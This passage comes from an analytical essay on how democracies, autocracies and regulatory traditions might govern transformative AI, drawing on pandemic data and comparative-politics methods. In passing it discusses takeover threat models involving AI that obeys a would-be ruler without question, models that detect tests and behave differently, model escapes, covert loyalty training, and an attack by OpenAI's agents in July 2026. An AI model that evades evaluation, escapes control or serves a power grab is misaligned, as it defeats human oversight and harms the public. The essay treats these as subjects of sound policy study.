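The historical evidence is mixed. Goldstein and Salib cite Norway, whose government has a large oil income and still responds to its people. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, which suggests that established institutions can survive such wealth. But *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites research finding that countries with oil-based economies are more likely to return to authoritarian rule after trying democracy. A more direct test would be whether established democracies become less responsive when a smaller share of their revenue comes from taxes on work.

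Redistribution also tends to stop at national borders. If American companies earned most of the world's AI income, unemployed people in Kenya would have no vote on how the US government taxed it.

### What gave democracies their advantage

In his literature review, von Knebel asks why elites agreed to share power and why democracies lasted. He finds that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed soldiers, taxes for wars and educated workers. Greater equality also made democracy less threatening to the rich, because a poor majority would demand less from them. Once established, democracies grew faster, won more of their wars and processed information better. One study he cites found that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic.

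Von Knebel argues that AI could take away each of these advantages. Rulers with drones need fewer soldiers, and automation reduces the need for educated workers. AI could also help a dictator process the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He considers two paths to dictatorship most plausible. In one, growing inequality makes redistribution more costly for the rich, who turn against democracy when they no longer need workers. In the other, automated forces make rulers less dependent on citizens and better able to suppress them. Economic growth may not be enough to protect democracy. Research he cites suggests that prosperity helps prevent democratic decline from starting but does not help stop it, and that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once decline has begun.

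Von Knebel admits that the evidence for several of these advantages is uncertain. A study of 132 countries found autocracies less innovative, but others found no link. Democracies may win more wars because they choose them more carefully. He also doubts that fear of armed revolt was the main cause of democracy, since gun ownership and democracy are only weakly correlated. Libyans were fairly well armed and still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. These doubts partly support democracy's defenders, because if democracies never had an advantage, they cannot lose it to AI. They also weaken the theory that elites granted the vote to prevent a revolution, although strikes and unarmed crowds can also frighten a government.

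Von Knebel explains democracy mostly by rulers' interests, as one would expect given that he concentrates on transitions that rulers started or helped along and leaves out revolutions. A democracy may not need the conditions that helped other democracies begin. India adopted universal suffrage when it was poor and mostly agricultural, and Costa Rica has remained a democracy since it abolished its army in 1948.

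Goldstein and Salib do not discuss his paper, but their point about revealing information is a partial reply to it. A dictator with better computers still needs to know what people think, and people who fear punishment hide it. Surveillance could reveal some of this through their behaviour, but frightened people may also behave as the government expects. If AI removes this weakness, autocracies should improve at planning and crisis management faster than democracies with similar technology.

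### A state too strong or too weak

Acemoglu and Robinson describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI able to match skilled experts at most mental tasks could push a country out of this corridor, towards either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

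AI could make the state too powerful by letting it watch everyone cheaply. Police mostly check camera footage after someone reports a crime, but AI could analyse all of it as it arrives and catch every minor offence. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Traffic officers can overlook such stops, but software makes every case visible. Enforcing every law perfectly could be oppressive, though Bullock and colleagues note that it might also push legislators to fix bad laws. AI could also centralise power within the government, because a few people could control how one system decides millions of cases that human officials now judge separately.

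The state could also become too weak. AI could help people hide money and create false identities, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than regulators can follow. New organisations made up mostly of AI agents might work so much better than governments that people stop relying on the state.

A government could have too much control over some people and too little over others. For example, it might track every payment to a benefit claimant while failing to understand a company that runs a million AI agents. Treating society as a single counterweight to the state makes this danger easy to miss.

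Bullock and colleagues also describe ways AI could strengthen free societies. American tax authorities often audit people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for an automated program to check. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. AI "digital twins" might represent citizens on questions they lack the time to study. But Bullock and colleagues worry that the twins could misrepresent people or be manipulated, and that citizens who delegate their political choices might no longer take a meaningful part in democracy.

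Goldstein and Salib see democracy as a way to change other institutions, which suggests that voters and legislators can adapt as technology moves the corridor. The history in Bullock and colleagues' own paper supports this, since democracies responded to industrialisation with social insurance and collective bargaining. The corridor theory does not predict which way AI will push a country. That depends partly on how quickly governments, companies and citizens adopt AI, which researchers can measure. If police forces get capable AI years before defence lawyers do, for example, the danger of an overpowering state is greater.

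### Seizing power with obedient machines

AI could also help someone take power suddenly. Leaders now depend on hundreds or thousands of people to carry out their orders, Davidson told Gultasli, and those people can delay or refuse. When President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, which helped the National Assembly meet and vote against him. A government or company could build AI to obey without question, so a leader with enough AI workers and robotic weapons might not need people who could refuse.

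Some critics of liberal optimism claim that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat all opposition. In that case it would hardly matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it first. If the head of an American government project refused to hand over its AI, Congress could pass a law and the president could send troops, but neither would help against an AI that could defeat the army.

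The claim assumes that the AI is far ahead of its rivals, obeys the person who wants power, and can turn its intelligence into physical force before anyone stops it. Goldstein and Salib dispute the first assumption in their reply to a related worry, that a dominant institution could use AI to fix its values in place forever. They argue that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, and that democracies have elections, divided powers and individual rights to prevent such dominance.

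History gives some reason to doubt that a takeover is inevitable, but it is a limited guide to a technology that has never existed. Perhaps the closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. The United States did not use it to conquer the world, and the scientists who built the bomb did not seize power. But a bomb cannot replace soldiers or run a ministry, so anyone who tried to rule with one would still have needed many people to cooperate.

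Much of the disagreement is about speed. Davidson estimates about a 50% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, will happen within five years. This is a personal judgement, and he acknowledges that bottlenecks could stop the process. He worries most about improvements in software, because a company could make them quickly and without building visible new data centres. If he is right, one developer could gain a decisive lead before the government or its rivals noticed. Existing checks have a much better chance of working if progress is slower or rivals can quickly copy each advance.

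Democracies could prepare in several ways, but each has a drawback. Davidson wants any AI that replaces officials to be able to refuse orders, as people can. Someone would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and outsiders would need to check that its developer had not secretly trained it to be loyal to the company. Spreading powerful AI widely would make it harder for one person to dominate, but would also give dangerous abilities to more people and could weaken the state. A country could instead keep people in the positions where refusal matters most, such as the military chain of command, but its forces might then react more slowly than a fully automated rival's.

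## Testing systems by outcome

Political systems can also be judged by their results instead of by arguments about how their institutions should behave. No country has yet had to govern transformative AI, so the results have to come from other problems. The COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious case, because it reached almost every country within a few months and governments responded in very different ways.

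### The pandemic in 177 countries

Two scorecards already rated countries' readiness for an outbreak. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first. The Joint External Evaluation was a voluntary review that the World Health Organization (WHO) set up after the West African Ebola epidemic. In both, as in the tests proposed for AI governance, experts list what a government ought to have and then check whether it has it.

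*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, The Lancet, 2022) examined whether such scores predicted infection rates and the share of infected people who died, across 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. The infection rate reflects how well a country stopped the virus from spreading, and the share who died reflects how well it protected people once they caught it. Both measures came from modelled estimates intended to correct for deaths governments had missed.

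The researchers first adjusted each country's results on infections and deaths to account for conditions that its government could not easily change. For infections, these included altitude, winter illness and national income. For deaths, they included the age of the population. The researchers then compared the adjusted results with 28 features of each country, including its preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption, electoral democracy and levels of trust. If none of the 28 mattered, the usual 5% significance threshold would still produce 1.4 false alarms on average, so they used a threshold of 0.18%. Finally, they checked whether people in more trusting and less corrupt countries had travelled less or accepted vaccines more readily.

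Neither the two scorecards nor measures of health-care capacity predicted either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, for example, had low preparedness scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death. Infections were, however, lower where more people said that most others can be trusted, where people had confidence in the government, and where there was less corruption. If these links are causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented 40.3% of the world's infections (uncertainty range 24.3% to 51.4%). The same change in trust in government might have prevented 12.9%. Neither kind of trust was significantly linked to the death rate among infected people.

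Neither electoral democracy nor government effectiveness, a close match for state capacity, had a significant link to either outcome. Either could still matter. Rich countries tend to have more capable governments, so adjusting for income may have removed part of the effect of capacity. The strict threshold also made small effects easy to miss. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

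Similar caution applies to the finding on trust. Countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each feature separately. They stress that their study was not designed to identify causes.

### Better data, different answers

Later researchers reached different conclusions about the scorecards, partly because they chose other dates. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries rated better prepared tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation between score and death rate of +0.52 on a scale from −1 to +1. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Preparation could therefore look harmful, useless or helpful depending on the month, even though the countries and their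 scores were the same.

Another problem was that a well-prepared country tests more people and records more of its deaths, which makes it look worse than a country that misses them. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) raise this objection to the early studies in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* They also argue that one cumulative number cannot capture how a government performed through several phases of a pandemic, or how much social and economic disruption it caused.

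Excess mortality avoids some of the counting problem. It is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, so it doesn't depend on the cause written on the death certificate. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality after adjusting for age. A follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that better-prepared countries kept more complete records. According to the GHS Index website, researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, took part in the 2023 study, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

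Missed deaths cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for them. Wealth may explain more of it. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and also found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker within the advanced and emerging economies when each group was analysed separately. Advanced economies scored 58 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for emerging ones, and had fewer excess deaths. The index may therefore have reflected wealth more than preparedness.

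One component of the index, the "risk environment", did well in both the 2023 study and Jang's. It includes government effectiveness and public confidence in the government, so state capacity and trust may matter after all. Because the component combines the two, the results don't show which matters more.

Stoto and colleagues defend the scorecards on different grounds. They argue that the scorecards are meant to find gaps that a country should fill, and that a laboratory can be necessary for a good response even if some countries with excellent laboratories respond badly. A checklist for governing AI deserves the same defence, but it has the same weakness, since leaders may not use a capacity their country has.

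### Regime type and honest counting

*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess mortality from March 2020 to December 2021. More democratic countries reported more COVID-19 deaths but did not have higher excess mortality, so autocracies seemed to have handled the pandemic better in official statistics but not in excess mortality. The gap between the two measures was larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people per month, or 1,270 deaths a month in a country of ten million.

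This does not prove that any particular government lied. The gap includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, and an official can keep the count low by choosing a narrow definition of a COVID-19 death. Neumayer and Plümper do, however, accuse Belarus of outright fabrication. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

The evidence that democracies saved more lives is weaker than the evidence that they counted deaths more honestly. Neumayer and Plümper found lower excess mortality in democracies, but the result was only marginally significant in the 93 countries with reliable death records and not significant in a larger sample of 158. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer relationship, with a correlation of −0.45 between democracy and excess mortality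 across 80 countries in 2020, but only ten of those countries were authoritarian.

Their measure of democracy, from the Economist Intelligence Unit, was also broad. It scores how well a government functions and how strongly the public supports democracy, as well as whether elections are free, so it mixes regime type with state capacity and perhaps with trust. Political culture had the strongest correlation of any component, at −0.54, while elections and pluralism had a weaker one, at −0.34. That may be why Bollyky and colleagues, who used a narrower measure centred on elections and political freedoms, found nothing significant. The pandemic gives no good reason to think that autocracies handle emergencies better, and only modest support for the view that democracies do.

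### China's exit and America's vaccines

Comparisons of many countries can hide that a government may do one part of the job well and another badly. China kept most people from catching COVID-19 for almost three years with mass testing, quarantine and regional lockdowns. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that about one person in 1,000 in China had been infected by the end of September 2021, compared with 433 in 1,000 worldwide.

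China's government relaxed its zero-COVID policy slightly on 11 November 2022 and abandoned most of it on 7 December. About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. Officials confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospital up to 30 January. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, estimated the actual number of COVID-19 deaths at 1.41 million.

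*Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found four national estimates of excess deaths, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. Researchers made these estimates without access to the official death records, using a survey, obituaries or internet searches, and the review rates all four as having a high risk of bias. The highest estimate, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has a margin of error from 0.71 million to 4.43 million.

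China's government was extremely good at enforcing its zero-Covid policy but much worse at replacing it. It used some of the policy's three years to prepare, and a billion people were fully vaccinated by September 2021. But their Chinese-made vaccines worked less well against the Omicron variant, and the government never authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for the general population.

Yet the policy as a whole may have saved lives. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used online searches for funerals and mourning, estimates that before the exit, 1.48 million fewer people died than expected. Subtracting the deaths in the exit wave still leaves about 767,000 fewer deaths than expected. A study that stops in September 2021 would therefore make China look very successful, one that covers only the exit would make it look disastrous, and one that covers the whole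 period might find that it did fairly well. Even 1.87 million deaths would be about 1.3 for every 1,000 people. The United States had reported more than 1.1 million COVID-19 deaths by March 2023, or over three for every 1,000. China's death rate would be that high only if the true toll were near the top of Xiao's range.

The United States contained the virus poorly but helped to produce vaccines very quickly. The American company Moderna began testing a vaccine in people in March 2020. In December, American regulators authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, 11 months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Competition helped, because several companies tried different designs at once. But the government also paid for much of Moderna's research and promised to buy millions of doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Markets and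 state coordination therefore each deserve part of the credit.

Judging political systems by national death counts leaves out the lives that American vaccines saved abroad. This is a serious flaw, since a system that produces inventions useful to everyone may be worth more than its results at home suggest.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Martín-Martín and colleagues suggest that their results may be relevant to catastrophes arising from new technology, but the pandemic differed from an AI emergency in ways that limit that relevance.

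Each government responded to the virus separately, which gave researchers 177 results to compare. A dangerous AI model would probably come from one of a few countries and could harm people in all of them. If it did, Norway's result would depend mostly on decisions made in California or Hangzhou, so it would be weak evidence of how well Norway governs.

Trust between strangers plausibly mattered in the pandemic because containing a virus depends on millions of people staying at home or getting vaccinated. A small number of developers build frontier AI, and one of them could be reckless even in a high-trust society. For AI, it may matter more whether rival companies and governments trust each other's promises to slow down, which none of the pandemic studies measured.

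Governments also had stronger reasons to fight the virus than they have to restrain AI. Hardly anyone profits from an epidemic, but companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from AI before anything goes wrong. China's willingness to lock down Shanghai is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an AI project central to its economic plans. The virus also evolved without being able to plan, whereas some AI models detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

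Countries that handled Covid badly in the spring of 2020 could learn from others and do better in the next wave, but a sufficiently bad mistake with AI might not allow a second attempt.

Counting AI incidents poses the same problem as counting COVID-19 deaths. A country with good monitoring and a free press will reveal more incidents than a country that hides them, so a low number could mean safety or secrecy. Researchers could check official COVID-19 figures against how far total deaths rose above normal. Nobody can do the same for AI, because there is no known normal number of incidents.

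China's exit is also relevant to proposals to pause AI development. If companies resumed training all at once, without better safeguards, much of the pause's benefit could disappear within months.

### Getting through superintelligence

In online debates about AI risk, some people hold political systems to a harsher standard. They ask whether a society using a given system would get through the creation of superintelligence without catastrophe. The present mix of capitalism, democracy and various kinds of authoritarian rule could fail this test even if it has served people well so far.

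One objection is that the test is too demanding for institutions that were not designed to govern transformative AI. Feudalism lasted for centuries, and its eventual replacement does not by itself show that it was bad for its time. A second objection is that if there are many ways to fail and few to succeed, almost any system would fail, so a failure would reveal little about which system is better.

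To illustrate the second objection, suppose system A fails with probability 0.95 and system B with probability 0.90. An observer knows that a distant society used one of them, and thinks each equally likely. If the society fails, the probability that it used A rises only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If it succeeds, the probability that it used B rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or 67%. The observer would need 13 independent failures to get evidence as strong as one success provides.

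In practice, we would know which system a society used but not how often that system fails. The calculation still works if 0.95 and 0.90 are a pessimist's and an optimist's estimates of the same system's failure rate. One failure would be only slight evidence for the pessimist's estimate over the optimist's.

The objection is only as strong as the assumption that every system is likely to fail, as the table shows when B gets better:

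| A's chance of failure | B's chance of failure | Probability of A after a failure | Probability of B after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 67% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 91% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 95% |

Failure to control superintelligence is strong evidence of bad government if a sensibly governed society would usually succeed, but not if the technical problem is so hard that almost every society would fail. People who disagree about what a failure shows therefore disagree mainly about how hard the problem is, and comparing constitutions won't settle that.

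Defenders of the test reply that surviving superintelligence matters so much that it is fair to criticise a system for failing, even if every existing rival would fail too. This is right, and compatible with the objection about evidence. In the first example, moving from A to B would double the chance of survival from 5% to 10%. Few political reforms could be worth more, but a single failure would provide little evidence that B was the better choice.

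The test also assumes that a political system faces superintelligence alone. Norway may be one of the best-governed countries in the world, but it is too small to build a superintelligence itself. American companies train most of the leading models, but they depend on chips and memory from Taiwan and South Korea, and many of their researchers come from other countries. If a race between the United States and China caused a disaster, the fault would lie partly in the relationship between the two countries, not just in either one's institutions. If nobody could make a superintelligence safe, a system could pass only by not building one.

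Competition also influences which political systems are tested. A society that accepted slower growth in exchange for caution might handle superintelligence better, but a faster society would probably build it first. The cautious society's survival would then depend on how well its rival handled it.

The survival test is therefore reasonable as a goal, but designers cannot use it to choose between systems beforehand. By the time anyone knew the result, it might be too late to change the system. Designers could instead study smaller failures, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which people can survive and investigate. They would still have to guess whether institutions that handle a small failure well would also handle a much larger one.

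### AI models as imaginary rulers

Simulation seems to offer a way to test political systems before the danger arrives. One proposal is to ask an existing AI model to imagine being an almost all-powerful ruler guided by a political tradition, such as democracy, Confucianism, Chinese Marxism or the American Constitution. Researchers would then see how it reinterpreted the tradition's main ideas in a world the founders never imagined, and how it treated noncitizens.

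The most interesting cases would be the difficult ones, because they could expose gaps in a constitution that ordinary politics has never tested. A ruler bound to hold fair elections would face the problem of mass-produced AI voters, which Goldstein and Salib raise, and have to decide whether creating them just before an election is fraud. One guided by Confucian ideas about family duty would have to decide what a digital person with no parents owes to anyone.

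But a model's answers may reflect its training text more than the institutions. It was trained on what judges, historians and novelists wrote about each tradition, and it can imitate them. English-language fiction includes Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines look after a rich and free society, while Chinese fiction includes Liu Cixin's less hopeful novels. If a model described a kinder future under one tradition, it might be repeating that tradition's fiction. The developer's training also influences the answers, since a model trained to be polite and cautious may give those traits to a dictator it is asked to play.

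Constitutional texts can also mislead. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press while Stalin's government was imprisoning and killing its critics. A model that followed the text might rule far more gently than Stalin did. Real governments are restrained partly by judges who will rule against them, officials who refuse illegal orders and voters who can remove them, but a single model simulating a ruler faces none of these checks.

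Researchers could separate the effect of a constitution's content from that of its reputation by swapping the names, giving the model the Soviet text labelled as Norway's and the Norwegian text labelled as the Soviet Union's. If the model's ruler postponed elections in 10% of trials under the Norwegian label and 40% under the Soviet one, whichever text it received, the difference would come entirely from the names. If the results depended on the text instead, researchers could change one clause at a time, for example by removing the power of courts to overrule the government, and see whether the ruler behaved differently.

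A more realistic simulation would give other AI models the roles of judges, generals, journalists and voters, each able to resist. Even then, how often the simulated general disobeyed would depend on the model's assumptions about how a general should act. Whether real soldiers would refuse an order depends on their training, their fear of punishment and what they expect other soldiers to do, and the model's training text may describe those things badly.

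The method would be more useful if a government planned to give an AI system real authority under a written charter. The model's answers would then be direct evidence of how it interprets that charter, rather than a substitute for human behaviour. Researchers might find a loophole before the government deployed the system. However, a model that recognised the simulation might rule differently once its decisions had real effects.

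## What comparing political systems can and cannot tell a designer

Anyone who compares political systems must first decide which countries to group together. Bradford's American, European and Chinese models are the usual starting point, but two recent attempts to sort governments by their AI policies produced quite different groupings.

### Sorting countries by their strategies

In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review), Antoine and Chalmers scored the most recent national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Grouping countries with similar scores gave four clusters.

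| Cluster | What the strategies emphasise | Some of the members |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Ethics and rules alongside other aims | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | The economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Practical delivery | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
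| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Little about any of the eight themes | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, United Arab Emirates |

None of the clusters matches any of the three models. Antoine and Chalmers argue that the familiar labels don't describe the same kind of thing. "American innovation" describes a goal, "European regulation" describes a method, and Chinese state-led development combines the two. This criticism of the labels is fair, but it applies less to traditions defined only by how they control companies.

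The clusters are also a poor guide to the law. All four include European Union members, and the same AI Act binds them all. A developer that moved its sales office from Italy to France would change clusters but still face the same rules for its models.

Strategy documents record what governments say they want, and a government may publish several that point in different directions. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025 to place the United States on their map, and they acknowledge that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it elsewhere. A reader could not have learned from either document that the Commerce Department was about to force Anthropic to suspend its latest models. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) had already found considerable variation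 among 22 countries and the EU.

CERRE sorts governments by how much control the state exerts over AI and by whether private power is concentrated in a few companies or dispersed. China combines strong state control with dispersed private power. The AI Act pushes the EU towards strong control over concentrated private power. Countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan face the same powerful foreign companies but have less control over them.

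The United States' position on this map has changed. CERRE describes the policy of early 2025 as a bet on competition, because the government dropped President Biden's safety order but continued its antitrust cases against the largest technology companies. The Action Plan that July treated energy, chips, data centres and models as parts of one national asset in a race with China. CERRE concludes that this brings federal policy closer to the Chinese approach, in which the state and private firms work closely together. It admits that the companies might have captured the government, rather than the government capturing them. Either possibility would put the United States in the same place on the map, but the two call for opposite reforms.

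The scheme has other weaknesses for a designer. It combines a state's ability and willingness to control AI into one measure, so a government that cannot act looks the same as one that prefers not to. CERRE also counts the power of China's very large AI companies as "dispersed" because they are subordinate to the state.

Events since then only partly fit the map. The June order against Anthropic looks like state direction, while September's White House accord let the companies choose their own auditors.

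### More traits than countries

Even when political systems are classified correctly, there are very few to compare. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, summed up the difficulty as "many variables, small number of cases". A researcher who wants to know whether one trait matters has to hold the others constant, and few countries are similar enough to allow that.

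Suppose four traits might affect how well a country governs AI, and each is either present or absent. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. Comparing three systems covers at most three of them and offers no direct evidence about the other 13 or more. If the six capacities were also treated as either present or absent, there would be 64 combinations.

| | Competitive elections | Courts that can overrule the government | State directs the AI industry | Several frontier developers at home |
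|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If China stopped a dangerous project within a week and the United States took three months, the reason could be competitive elections, independent courts or state direction, because the two countries differ in all three. South Korea combines state direction with such elections and courts, so if it also acted within a week, state direction would look like the better explanation. But comparing the four systems could not separate the effect of elections from that of courts, because each system has both or neither. Hong Kong before 2020 had independent courts without competitive elections for its leader, so one can exist without the other, but Hong Kong never had to govern a frontier developer.

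The answers in the table are also debatable. A reader persuaded by CERRE might say that the American government now directs its AI industry. On that reading, state direction could no longer explain the difference between the United States and China.

To reduce the problem, Lijphart suggests that researchers add countries or historical periods, merge traits that express much the same thing, focus on the few traits that are theoretically important, or choose countries that are alike in most other respects. Each option has a drawback. For example, merging elections and courts into "democracy" would leave three traits and only eight combinations, but a designer may need to know which of the two to build first.

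### Eight countries and three conditions

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, tried to consider several conditions at once to explain why some countries govern AI centrally while others spread the work among local governments, companies and other groups. They studied the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia.

Sun and Chen used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. The researcher scores each country between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a set, such as "high-income countries", and then looks for combinations of conditions that consistently occur with the outcome. Their three conditions were income, capacity for AI research and development, and level of ethical risk.

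High income and strong research capacity together went with decentralised governance. Weak research capacity went with centralised governance when combined with either high income or high ethical risk. Sun and Chen conclude that income and research capacity influence governments' choices more than risk does. If they are right, this is discouraging, because it suggests that governments shape their institutions more around the industry they have or want than around the dangers.

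The evidence is fragile, however. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but the eight countries cover only five of them. When Sun and Chen required a slightly closer fit, high income and strong research no longer sufficed for decentralised governance unless ethical risk was also high, and they describe the original result as not robust. Their scoring also counts seven of the eight countries as more rich than poor, so the sample provides little evidence about the effect of income.

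The three conditions do not explain the large difference in decentralisation between Germany and Singapore. Both countries have the maximum score for income, almost the same score for research (0.54 and 0.52) and a low score for risk, yet Germany scores 0.69 for decentralisation and Singapore 0.18. Sun and Chen explain Singapore's low score by its tradition of central planning, which is plausible but was not one of their conditions.

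Sun and Chen's most surprising result is that China scores as the most decentralised system, at 0.97 compared with 0.88 for the United States. They measured decentralisation partly by the number of local AI policies, open models and developer communities, and China has many of each. CERRE, which looked at whether companies can resist the government, put China among the most tightly controlled systems. Both can be right, since Beijing can encourage cities to experiment and still overrule them. But a designer who read only one of the two would conclude that China shows what decentralisation can do or what central control can do, depending on which they read.

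Sun and Chen also explain what governments choose rather than whether those choices work. They recommend a "balanced" approach, mostly based on examples. In one example, Russia's government relied more on private companies in its 2019 policies, and the country's AI publications and patents grew faster between 2018 and 2019 than in the years before and after. But a policy introduced in 2019 had hardly any time to affect that year's patents.

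### Borrowed rules and shared companies

Statistical comparison works best when each case is independent. Anthropologists noticed long ago that two societies may share a custom because one copied it from the other, a difficulty Lijphart mentions as Galton's problem. If ten villages copied their marriage rules from an eleventh, the eleven villages are not separate tests of a theory about marriage.

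AI laws spread in the same way. According to CERRE, New York brought the final version of its RAISE Act close to California's law, apparently to reduce friction between the two. If both laws work well, that will be weaker evidence for their approach than if the states had designed them separately. Rivalry also links countries' policies. CERRE reports that the EU, the United States and China all changed position in early 2025 in response to DeepSeek's success, the new Trump administration and the Draghi report on Europe's competitiveness.

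A more serious difficulty is that these systems regulate the same companies. OpenAI answers to the European Commission for the models it sells in Europe, to California for its safety framework and to its own board under the White House accord. It also improved its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. If its agents behave better in 2027, supporters of European regulation, Californian law and voluntary commitments can all claim the credit. Comparing OpenAI's record in Europe with its record in the United States wouldn't show who was right, because a model that one system made safer would be safer in both places.

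### Rich countries and countries with laboratories

Political systems can differ in their results for reasons unrelated to how they govern, such as wealth. Suppose regulators in rich countries catch 80% of violations and regulators in poor countries catch 40%, whatever tradition they follow. If nine out of ten countries with rights-based regulation are rich, their regulators will catch 76% on average. If only three out of ten countries with state coordination are rich, their regulators will catch 52%. Rights-based regulation would seem much better, even though the gap comes entirely from wealth.

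Researchers can account for wealth by comparing countries of similar wealth, which is possible with 20 countries but not with three. The pandemic studies covered far more countries and still did not establish whether high preparedness scores reflected good preparation or wealth.

The location of developers can also distort comparisons between countries. Most escapes by frontier models will happen where companies train and test them, so the United States will probably have more escapes than France under almost any law. A low number of French incidents would mainly reflect how few frontier laboratories France has.

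The size of a country's AI industry may also affect how strictly the country regulates it. Critics of European regulation say that strict rules keep the industry small. CERRE describes middle powers with small AI industries that avoid such rules because the burden would fall on domestic companies already struggling against larger foreign rivals. Finding weak AI industries in lightly regulated countries therefore would not show that light regulation had failed.

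### From today's AI to transformative AI

All the evidence about how political systems govern AI comes from AI less capable than the kind people worry about most. Past results support a forecast only if the causes that produced them will still operate.

For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a faulty medical device because it knows the manufacturer, hospitals know which devices they have, and a device does not copy itself. The FDA's success is good evidence that recalls could work for AI systems that run on the developer's own servers, but almost no evidence that they could work for an open-weight model that a million people have downloaded, or for a model that has escaped. A designer has to identify the steps a recall depends on and check whether each would still work, because the FDA's overall record does not show this.

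The amount of work matters as well as its difficulty. An office of 140 people may handle ten serious incidents a year very well but be overwhelmed by a thousand, even if its powers and competence stay the same.

Some evidence should carry over better to transformative AI because it concerns people rather than AI. Judges who regularly rule against their country's government, employees who report their employer's misconduct, and officials who refuse illegal orders all show an independence that does not depend on how capable the latest model is. But this evidence applies only as long as people hold those positions, and AI may replace some of them.

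### What a failure can prove

"Market-led governance is sufficient" is a strong claim, so one clear failure can refute it. If "sufficient" means that developers always notice when their own agents attack another company, the claim is false, because OpenAI took a week to notice in July 2026. A defender can instead claim that developers usually notice. Lijphart warns against rejecting that kind of claim because of a single exception, which weakens it but does not refute it unless exceptions become numerous.

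A political system that usually prevents disaster may still be inadequate for very large risks. If it prevented disaster in 95% of years, it would have only about a 36% chance of getting through 20 years without one. Someone who says that a tradition is sufficient for transformative AI therefore needs to say how reliable it would be and for how long.

Failures are much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, that no tradition could succeed. Imagine three countries that try three designs, each of which really has an even chance of working. All three would still fail one time in eight. If each design had a 20% chance, all three would fail about half the time. Three failures are therefore quite compatible with designs worth trying again, and they say even less about designs that nobody has tried. (If almost every possible system would fail, as some pessimists believe, another failure is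 less informative still.)

Rost's argument about incomprehensible AI better supports the claim that no tradition could succeed, because it would also apply to untried designs.

### Why the missing part may not help

A table of strengths and weaknesses may show that the United States lacks Europe's powers of inspection, but it does not follow that the United States should add them. The same problem arises in economics, where perfectly competitive markets have been proved efficient. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory of the second best, which shows that if one condition for an ideal cannot be met, meeting the others is not necessarily the best policy. Governments therefore cannot assume that they should make real markets as competitive as possible.

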